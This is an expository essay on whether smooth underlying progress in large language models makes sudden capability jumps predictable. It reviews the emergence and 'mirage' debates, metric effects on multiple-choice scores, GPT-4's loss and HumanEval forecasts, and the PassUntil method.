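# Does smooth underlying progress make sudden AI capability gains predictable?

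## What smooth progress must supply before it can yield a forecast

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in huge collections of text. Developers improve them mostly by scaling, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), training text, and compute (the arithmetic operations used in training). As scale grows, the average error in predicting the next token, called the *pretraining loss*, falls in a regular pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites curves that follow this pattern across more than seven orders of magnitude.

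Particular abilities often arrive less regularly. A *jump* is a rise from near-zero or chance success to substantial success over a short stretch of scale or training. One example comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, neither OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) nor DeepMind's later Chinchilla did better than chance. As Wei and colleagues recount, GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the ordinary one-directional design, after training with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly five times the compute of the largest earlier models.

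Many people now assume that a careful observer could have predicted sudden jumps in AI capability, because finer measurements of several such jumps show steady underlying progress.

### Sharpness and unpredictability

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) distinguished two properties of emergent abilities. Sharpness means that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present, and unpredictability means that the scale at which this happens seems impossible to foresee. They argued that some claimed jumps are *metric artifacts*, which come from how researchers score success and give way to a gradual rise when the same outputs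 are scored more finely.

The claim that a jump was a metric artifact easily leads to a much stronger one, that someone could have foreseen the jump. The computer scientist Andrew Ng drew this conclusion explicitly in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). After explaining the artifact, he wrote that developers who keep testing and monitoring their systems will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the quantities underlying the jumps as following a "smooth, predictable power law", whereas another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treats the abilities themselves as inherently unpredictable.

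Whether a change is abrupt and whether it can be predicted are separate questions. A solar eclipse is abrupt, yet astronomers publish its timing decades ahead. An exchange rate usually moves by small amounts, yet hardly anyone can say where it will be next year. Showing that an AI ability grows gradually therefore doesn't show that its growth is predictable. The 2022 definition of emergence has a similar gap. If smaller models all score zero, extrapolating those scores won't predict a later jump, but some other measurement might have.

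In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer for six jumping tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The loss improved smoothly across small models even though their scores were near chance, but this did not enable the team to predict the scale at which the jumps would occur. Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei granted that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. On one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss had a large kink. These results are good evidence that a smooth curve does not by itself provide a forecast, though one team's failure on six tasks is weak evidence that nobody could have done better.

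### Forecasts and early warnings

A *forecast* is a statement, made before the result, of whether, when or how strongly a capability will appear. For Word in Context, it would have been correct to forecast that a larger model of the ordinary design would beat chance, and that this would happen somewhere between 3 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 operations. An expected score for PaLM would have been a forecast of how strongly the capability would appear. Smooth progress helps most in predicting whether a capability will appear. If the underlying quantity keeps improving towards perfection, the ability will probably arrive at some scale. Wei broadly accepts this, and adds that researchers had not sufficiently studied how accurately they could predict that scale.

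An *early warning* is a more modest goal than a forecast. It is an alarm raised during training, or between one model and the next, before the capability appears. It requires a signal that reliably changes beforehand, but not a scaling curve. *Lead time* is the training steps, compute or calendar time between the alarm and the capability's appearance, and it has to be long enough for someone to act. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a run in which the capability never appears, so a researcher who studies only successful runs will never find one.

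A fair test also repeats the run with different *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights. A signal that precedes the sudden gain under one seed may not do so under another. Much of the work on hidden progress concerns *grokking*, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. Performance on unseen examples stays flat in between, so this period is a natural place to look for a signal.

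A laboratory deciding whether to pay for a training run needs a forecast, because an alarm halfway through comes after much of the money has been spent. An alarm is enough for deciding whether to halt a run already under way.

### The hurdle and the four conditions

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. As she trains, the height she can jump rises continuously, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose her jumps scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. At an average of 90 centimetres she clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, at 95 centimetres about 16%, at one metre half the time, and at 110 centimetres about 98%. Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the same structure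 as P(Z > τ), where Z is a score that changes smoothly with scale and τ is the threshold it must exceed.

Her coach really could forecast the first clearance. He can do so because four conditions hold, and a forecaster of AI capabilities needs the same four:

1. A measure. There must be a *progress measure*, a quantity, read from a model's outputs or internals, that changes gradually while the behaviour of interest has not yet appeared. Someone must be able to name it and compute it at that point.
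2. A trend. The measure must go on changing in the same way beyond the data.
3. A *link*, the rule that turns a value of the progress measure into a rate of success at the behaviour. The forecaster must know it beforehand.
4. A *threshold*, the value of the progress measure at which the behaviour becomes reliable enough to matter. The forecaster must know this too.

The coach knows the jumper's height, her training log, the spread of her jumps and that the bar is at one metre. Barak doubts that people who study language models usually have this kind of information. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, need several things to go right together, and one wrong step in a long chain can throw off the rest. Often nobody knows how to split such a task into simpler, predictable parts, "especially not before we solve the task". So even if we could predict exactly the loss of a model trained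 with N operations, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

Researchers can compute pretraining loss before a capability appears, but it is a coarse measure. Zhao describes a simple theory in which a network learns discrete skills and its loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. In that theory, a network can learn a skill that matters for one token in a million while its total loss barely changes. A task-specific measure works better where one exists. For addition, researchers can check the probability that a model gives to each correct digit, but they can't do the same for a proof that no mathematician has found, because they don't have the correct answer. Grokking experiments have had a related difficulty, since researchers built some of their internal measures from the finished solution. As Wei and colleagues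 point out, nobody knows the full range of tasks that a model can perform from a prompt. Some abilities will therefore have no measure because no one thought to test for them.

Whether trends continue is harder to settle by argument, but the dispute over AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, is instructive. Ng cites it as the product of many years of gradual improvement that only looked sudden to the public. In a 2021 comment that appears in LessWrong's discussion of the mirage paper, a commenter rejects this kind of reading. Progress in the older tree-search programs had stagnated, and in 2021 programs that used tree search alone still did not approach human champions. "Trends happen, until they stop," the commenter wrote. The commenter seems right about this case, because the trend continued through the arrival of a new method that nobody could have predicted from the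 trend itself.

A change of method can also shift the scale at which an ability appears. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, yet a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters, and less training compute, did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suspect that better training data and differences in design explain the result. Anyone who had extrapolated from the older models would have expected these abilities later than they arrived.

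The link can fail even when the measure and its trend are excellent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely models' scores on individual questions track training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it might write, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's probability relative to the listed options only, and it fell further when the score was plain accuracy.

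The cause is that a model gets the mark only if it gives the right option a higher probability than each of the wrong options offered. Suppose the right option's probability climbs smoothly from 10% to 20% as the model grows, while the most tempting wrong option climbs from 8% to 25%. The smaller model answers correctly and the larger one does not. Forecasting the mark therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options. A smooth scoring rule does not by itself make performance predictable. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of the options, tracked compute no better than the relative probability of the right option did.

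The threshold depends on who is using the model. The *pass rate* is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed. A pass rate of 1% is nearly worthless to someone who gets one attempt, but someone who can make 100 attempts and easily check each one will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The same model may therefore be well short of the threshold for the first person and past it for the second.

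### A task with many steps

If a task takes k steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^k. Here p is the progress measure and p^k is the link. Ng uses k = 10 for a combination lock with ten digits to get right, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use the same formula with k as the number of tokens in the answer.

| Success per step (p) | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
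| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.96 | 66% | 29% | 2% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

In the column for 30 steps, raising the success rate per step from 0.96 to 0.98 nearly doubles the success rate for the whole task. In the row for 0.97, the same model looks competent on a 30-step task and close to hopeless on a 100-step task.

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact value of p. Assume, purely for illustration, that the error per step, 1 − p, halves with each tenfold rise in compute. To succeed half the time, a model needs a p of about 0.977 on a 30-step task (an error of 2.3% per step) and about 0.993 on a 100-step task (an error of 0.69%). Cutting the error by that factor of 3.3 takes about 1.7 halvings, so the longer task needs about 10^1.7, or roughly 50, times as much compute.

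So the longer task needs about 50 times the compute. A forecaster who mistakes a 100-step task for a 30-step one will expect the capability at about a fiftieth of the compute it needs, even with a perfect curve for p. Under the same assumption, getting k wrong by a factor of two shifts the compute forecast by about a factor of ten. On Barak's argument, people may not know k until someone has solved the task.

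Mistakes about the threshold or the trend do comparable damage to a forecast. If users of the 30-step task need 90% success instead of 50%, the error per step has to fall to about 0.35%, which takes about 500 times as much compute. If the error per step stops falling at 1%, the success rate on the 100-step task never exceeds 37%, no matter how much compute is added.

All of this assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate, which real steps do not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call the constant error rate in their own formula "empirically false", but defend the approximation because its curves resemble the published jumps. That resemblance is a fair defence of an explanation, but it is not enough for a forecast. If each of 30 steps succeeds 97% of the time, independence gives a 40% success rate for the whole task, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. It is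 97% if all the steps fail in the same 3% of attempts. The rate falls to 10% if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, because each step then spoils a different 3% of attempts, or 90% in total.

More likely, some instances of a task are easier than others. Suppose that in half the instances no step ever fails, and in the other half each step succeeds with probability 0.94. The average success rate per step is still 0.97. But the success rate over 100 steps is about 50%, while raising 0.97 to the 100th power gives about 5%.

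Error correction also changes the link between per-step success and task success, because one failed step no longer has to fail the whole task. Suppose a system detects 90% of its failed steps and can retry each of those once. Success per step rises from 0.97 to about 0.996, and success on the 100-step task rises from 5% to 68%. If the system detects only half of its failures, task success rises to 21%. The first-attempt success rate, p, stays at 0.97 in both cases. The gains come from detecting mistakes, an ability with its own trend, so a forecaster who tracks only p will miss them.

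Discarding wrong paths can even produce a critical point. *A Simple Explanation for the Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an idealised model that keeps several candidate answers and, at each step, extends every candidate with each token it classifies as eligible. If there are M possible tokens and the classifier wrongly accepts a token with probability ε, each candidate gains about Mε wrong continuations per step. When Mε is below 1, the expected number of wrong candidates stays bounded however long the answer is; at 0.9, it levels off near nine. When Mε is above 1, the expected number grows exponentially, passing 150,000 by the hundredth step at 1.1, and accuracy is no longer guaranteed.

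In that idealised case the jump is sharp, and anyone who knows M and ε can predict where it will occur. The length of the answer, which largely determines success under p^k, hardly matters once Mε is safely below 1. A smoothly falling error rate is compatible with either link, so the forecaster must establish separately whether and how well the system can discard its mistakes.

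## Arithmetic in GPT-3: a jump explained after it happened

OpenAI trained GPT-3 at several sizes, and the smaller versions could barely add two three-digit numbers. The version with 6 billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci repeat these figures in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* as a striking case of an abrupt gain, because overall loss falls smoothly as models grow.

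In a paper published three years after GPT-3, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that such models had been improving gradually all along. They explained the jump with the p^k formula from the previous section, where p is the chance of getting one digit right and k is the number of digits. Many people who believe jumps are foreseeable cite this paper, so it matters what the researchers tested.

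### Scoring the same answers twice

In March 2023 the public could query four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The team asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt, and scored the answers in two ways. Exact match gives a mark only if the whole answer is right. Token edit distance counts the tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer is 9724, exact match gives 9734 the same zero as gibberish, even though only one digit is wrong.

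When answers were four or five digits long, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump, but token edit distance on the same outputs improved gradually with model size. The choice of metric therefore accounts for at least some of the sharpness. It is harder to say how much, because there were only four models, the largest was 26 times the size of the next, and Berti and colleagues see irregularities in the curves that the 2023 team called smooth.

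A second experiment kept exact-match scoring but used a larger test. A model that gets one sum in 1,000 right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, which makes it look the same as a model that can't add at all. On 10,000 sums, it will get about ten right. With enough problems, all four models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

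This is probably the most useful result in the paper for a forecaster, because it shows an early signal in the score that users care about. Berti and colleagues object that the team plotted these results on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look like one more even step. They are right about the plot, but their objection concerns how sharp the rise is, and a forecaster can still predict a sharp rise if it can be worked out from the lower scores.

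The team then examined published results on BIG-Bench tasks beyond arithmetic. They used an "emergence score", which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of a jump on any task. In a list of jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, only 4 metrics appeared, and more than 92% of the jumps occurred under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade (accuracy on multiple-choice questions). On tasks where Google's LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score.

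Berti and colleagues say the team counted only emergence scores above 100, a cut-off they consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get just 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. A lower cut-off would find more jumps, but not necessarily under more metrics. Wei's list, which uses no cut-off, also suggests that jumps appear under only a few metrics. Another weakness is that the 92% figure partly reflects how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics.

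Finally, the team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the photographs whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the ability to rebuild them seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network labelled every image in a set correctly. So a metric can create a jump by itself, though this doesn't show that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. The team claimed only that this seems to have happened in some cases.

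### The claim about prediction and its reception

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use the word "predictable" throughout the paper. They write in the abstract that linear or continuous metrics produce "smooth, continuous, predictable changes in model performance". Their experiments support a narrower sense of the word. They correctly predicted how changing the metric, enlarging the test or lengthening the answers would affect the curves of existing models. They did not use a trend fitted to the three smaller models to forecast the fourth, or forecast any model they had not tested.

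"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is cautious about forecasting. Its discussion says that continuous metrics are "probably better for accurate scaling forecasts" and that anyone who prefers a metric such as exact match may need a lot of test data. It also warns readers not to take the paper as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities.

Much of this caution soon disappeared. The preprint came out on 28 April 2023, a few weeks after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable emergent capabilities. On 8 May, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published an article about the paper, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). It attributes to Schaeffer the view that "we can perhaps put that particular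 concern about AI to bed". Under a heading that says artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable, it quotes him as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The stronger claim came partly from Schaeffer, the lead author, but he made it in an interview, and the paper's experiments on sums and products don't support it. Predicting the arrival of a general intelligence would require a way to measure abilities that nobody has yet listed, and a trend that continues to hold for systems that don't exist yet.

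The paper was given an oral presentation at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (February 2024) said in its opening summary that the abilities develop "gradually and predictably", depending on how one measures them. The full article, which Nautilus reprinted, was more careful. It quoted the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said. The simpler claim has persisted. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) summarises the finding as improvement that tends to be "smooth and predictable" under linear metrics.

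### What a forecaster could have known in 2020

Edit distance is an old measure, and OpenAI could have computed it for the small GPT-3 models before training the large one. But Schaeffer's team chose it as the measure of progress after the jump was known. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the worry that such choices reflect hindsight. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, says that gradual progress measures indicate that learning is predictable if someone can identify the right measure "pre-hoc", meaning beforehand, and if that measure faithfully tracks the capability. A quantity can follow a smooth trend and still have little to do with the skill in question. The survey calls the 2023 evidence "anecdotal" and considers it unclear whether the measures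 proposed so far are faithful.

Even for addition, a forecaster in 2020 would have had several measures to choose from, and these can rank models differently. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000, while a model that answers 9699 has three digits wrong but is off by only 25. The first model is better if we count wrong digits, and the second is better if we measure numerical error. The formula p^k gives a reason to count digits, but Schaeffer's team did not publish that argument until 2023.

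Wei replied to the mirage argument by considering what users want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants only 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it seems unhelpful and would be arbitrary to assign. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) extends the point to policy, where the score that matters may also be all-or-nothing. This reply counters the idea that the jump was unreal, but it is weaker against a forecaster, who can use any quantity that predicts accurately, even an arbitrary one. Wei accepted this and relied more on the lack of evidence for any such quantity.

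He also denied that smooth surrogates always exist, citing the kink in cross-entropy (the loss on the correct answer) on phonetic transliteration. Wei and colleagues had earlier found three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers on which models' scores jumped under every available metric, including some that give partial credit. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the partial-credit metrics are themselves sharp. Schaeffer's team showed this in simulations for BLEU and one version of ROUGE, metrics that compare runs of words in the model's answer with a reference text. BLEU can even give zero to a three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly, because the answer contains no run of four words. The kink in cross-entropy is much harder to dismiss, since the mirage argument assumes that the loss falls smoothly.

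The best defence of the mirage paper is that a smooth surrogate metric makes prediction possible, whereas forecasters can't extrapolate from a series of zero scores. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check. In the 2023 formula, the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of model size. It is 4.6 at 6 billion parameters, where accuracy is 1%, and 2.5 at 13 billion, where accuracy is 8%. Continuing the same power law to 175 billion gives about 0.34, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, compared with the 80% that GPT-3 scored.

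That forecast is surprisingly close, which counts in favour of the defence, but it was made by someone who already knew the answer. A curve with two free parameters can be fitted to any two points. Rounding alone lets the forecast range from 60% to 83%, because the 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5% and the 8% anything from 7.5% to 8.5%. The 13-billion-parameter model had also already begun to succeed. A forecaster with only the 6-billion-parameter model and a few smaller ones that scored zero would have needed a much larger test to make this forecast.

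A surrogate can track the score far less closely on other tasks, such as unscrambling words. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) applies token edit distance to that task. The distance improved steadily at first and then went flat, while exact match jumped. Edit distance separated easy questions from hard ones poorly and correlated only weakly with exact match. A second graded score also correlated poorly with it, so even a precise forecast of that graded score would not have reliably predicted exact match.

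In his reply Wei also sketched a proper test of a surrogate, which is to use small models to predict a large model's loss and then convert that loss into accuracy. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reviews the many two-stage forecasts of this kind that researchers have tried since. Wei's remark that there was no substantial evidence is therefore out of date, but the results are mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learns to forecast accuracy from a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. That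 is good forecasting, but the average doesn't show how well the method does on tasks that jump, and the method relies on past accuracy as well as on a smooth surrogate.

### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice mark

Unlike written sums, multiple-choice tests list wrong answers alongside the right one. In 2024, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a group that included all three people who wrote the mirage paper, examined how these wrong answers affect prediction. As the previous section described, they found that scores on individual questions track compute less and less closely over the three steps that turn the log-probability of the right answer into the final mark.

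1. Take the log-likelihood of the right option, another name for its log-probability, and turn it back into a probability. This keeps models in the same order, so it does no harm to a correlation based on ranks.
2. Divide that probability by the total for all the listed options. The result is the right option's share. Most of the damage happens here, because the wrong options enter the calculation for the first time.
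3. Give a mark if the right option has the largest share, and nothing otherwise. Accuracy is the average of these marks.

In an invented example, three models of increasing size answer the same question, which has one right option and three wrong ones. Each model divides its probability between these four options and other text.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
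| Right option | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong option A | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Wrong option B | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong option C | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The right option's probability doubles at each step, so its logarithm rises in a straight line. The mark goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1 because the medium model gives wrong option A a higher probability than the right option. The Brier score also gets worse and then better.

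Suppose a forecaster extends the straight line to a fourth model and correctly predicts 16% for the right option. She also knows that the three wrong options will total 24%, so the right option will have 40% of the probability on the four options. She still can't tell whether the model's answer will be marked correct. If the wrong options get 8% each, the right option wins. If option A gets 20% and the other two wrong options get 2% each, the right option loses to A.

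If the correct option's share is above 50%, the model is sure to get the mark, and with four options, a share below 25% means it is sure to miss it. Anything in between can go either way. A model that is only starting to beat chance is likely to have many questions in that range, so the link between share and mark is weakest about where someone trying to predict a jump needs it most.

These accidents need not cancel out over a whole test. If a model gives the right option 40% of the probability on each of 100 questions, it could score 100 or zero, depending on how it spreads the other 60% among the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues therefore argue that a forecaster must predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question, because an average over the test is little help in predicting whether one particular wrong option will get the highest probability.

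The evidence for the steady loss of correlation is broad. The models ranged from tiny to 13 billion parameters, and the expected order of the metrics held in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations. But a score can correlate weakly with compute and still be predictable. A score that switches from 0 to 1 at a certain scale correlates imperfectly with compute, but anyone who knows that scale can forecast the score exactly. The stronger part of the paper is the mechanism, which shows what information is missing.

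The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023 but tracked compute no better than the right option's share in 2024, which is a problem for the popular reading of the mirage paper. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that the score measures the right thing. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first letter has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each letter 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks far better even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

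Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues see a possible way forward in fitting a separate trend for each wrong option, because on several benchmarks the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. However, for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. The team also had the scores of entire model families when they did the analysis, and they acknowledge that they did not backtest it by fitting trends to the smaller models and checking them against the larger ones.

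## GPT-4 and coding problems: a forecast made before the result

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI had already made forecasts of the kind that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues left untested. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company could not tune such a large training run by trial and error, so it developed training methods that behave predictably across model sizes. It then used small models to forecast two things about GPT-4.

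The first forecast was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. This is good evidence that the trend in loss continued, but the loss doesn't show which programs GPT-4 can write.

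### Forecasting a pass rate

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, which check automatically whether a solution works. OpenAI used the formula

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the mean runs over a group of problems. The company fitted the positive constants α and k to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve has the same form as the one in the rough check on GPT-3's sums, with compute in place of model size.

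Suppose, as an invented example, that the negative logarithm of the pass rate halves with every tenfold rise in compute.

| Share of the final model's compute | Negative log of pass rate | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1/10,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1/100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1/10 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 75% |

A developer who gave each model one try per problem would see almost no successes in the first two rows and then a steep climb. With many thousands of tries per problem, the developer could measure the first three rows, fit the curve and forecast the last row. OpenAI was in roughly that position, since the largest of its small models had a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

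OpenAI registered its HumanEval forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups, according to how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI published a plot for the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, and GPT-4's result fell almost exactly on the predicted curve. The company says the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

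The mean log pass rate differs from the score people usually quote because one problem that the model rarely solves lowers it much more. Suppose a model solves each of 24 problems on 99% of attempts and a 25th on 1%. Its average pass rate is 95%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 82%. OpenAI notes that larger models occasionally get worse at individual problems. One such problem in the easiest group could have caused the miss, though OpenAI doesn't give a cause.

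This forecast mainly tested one of the four conditions, the trend. The measure was the pass rate itself, so the link was trivial. OpenAI didn't need a threshold because it was forecasting a number rather than the arrival of a usable skill. The trend held across a factor of 1,000 in compute, which is impressive.

OpenAI's forecast covered only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, given a large number of tries. The method averages the logarithms of pass rates, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single unsolved problem would make the average infinite. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that its small models could already solve occasionally. It hypothesised that the same relationship holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it could not check this for problems that its small models never solved, where a new ability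 would be most surprising.

### Hindsight Neglect

The same report includes a case in which a trend reversed. Hindsight Neglect is a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and wins. The right answer is still no, because the bet loses about $90 on average.

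*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the worked examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In all of them, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. A model can wrongly infer that winning makes a bet good, and then fail on the test question, where the outcome doesn't match the odds.

Accuracy on the task fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presents the task as an example of capabilities that "remain hard to predict". A forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller models would have predicted even lower accuracy for GPT-4. The smaller models' scores were easy to measure, so more samples would only have made the forecaster more confident in the wrong prediction.

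The decline is easier to understand. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models assign to wrong options, and here the wrong answer was especially easy to mistake for the right one. A forecaster who knew this could have seen that the decline might reverse, but not which model would reverse it.

### What a hundred failures leave open

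If a small model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, so after n straight failures a forecaster can say with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%, since 0.97^100 is 4.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

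At a pass rate of 3%, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So even after 100 failures, an evaluator can't rule out a 95% chance that the next 100 attempts will include a success.

Scores of zero also hide the trend, as they did for GPT-3's sums. In the invented table above, the second model's pass rate is 100 times the first's, but if each model attempted a problem 100 times, both would score zero about 36% of the time.

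### PassUntil

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this difficulty by letting the number of attempts vary. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until one or two pass, then divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimated pass rate is 0.05%. An estimate from one success is rough. If the true rate is 0.1%, the first success has a 5% chance of coming within about 50 attempts and a 5% chance of taking more than about 3,000.

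The team trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Each series had seven models, from about 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The team used results from the six smaller models in each series to forecast the largest. The fitted law gives the pass rate as exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants.

Hu and colleagues derived this law from the behaviour of loss:

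1. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
2. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the losses on the tokens.
3. If each of those losses falls towards zero as the same power of N, their sum does too.

The derivation assumes that one way of writing the correct answer is far more likely than any other, and that all the tokens improve at the same rate. Both assumptions can fail for programs, so the law needs testing.

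Problems also differ greatly in difficulty. In one series, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved one HumanEval problem on 80% of attempts and another on only 0.8%, and the three smallest models never solved the harder one. An average over both would mostly reflect the easy problem. OpenAI had handled this by grouping problems, whereas Hu's team fitted a curve to each one. When a problem had too few successes to fit a curve, they forecast the loss on its correct answer and converted that loss into a pass rate using a relationship found on easier problems.

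The table compares the 2.4-billion-parameter models' pass rates with the forecasts. Date Understanding consists of questions about dates, and in Emoji Movie the model must name a film from emojis.

| Task and training data | Observed | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
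| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the top row, where the forecast is off by only 0.05% of the observed rate. A match that close is partly luck, because the sampling error in the observed rate is almost certainly larger than that. On Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, the per-problem forecast is 19% too high. It is still useful, because the pass rate is about one in 400, and a small test with one attempt per problem would probably record that as zero.

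However, the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model extrapolated to only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, while OpenAI's extrapolated to 1,000 times.

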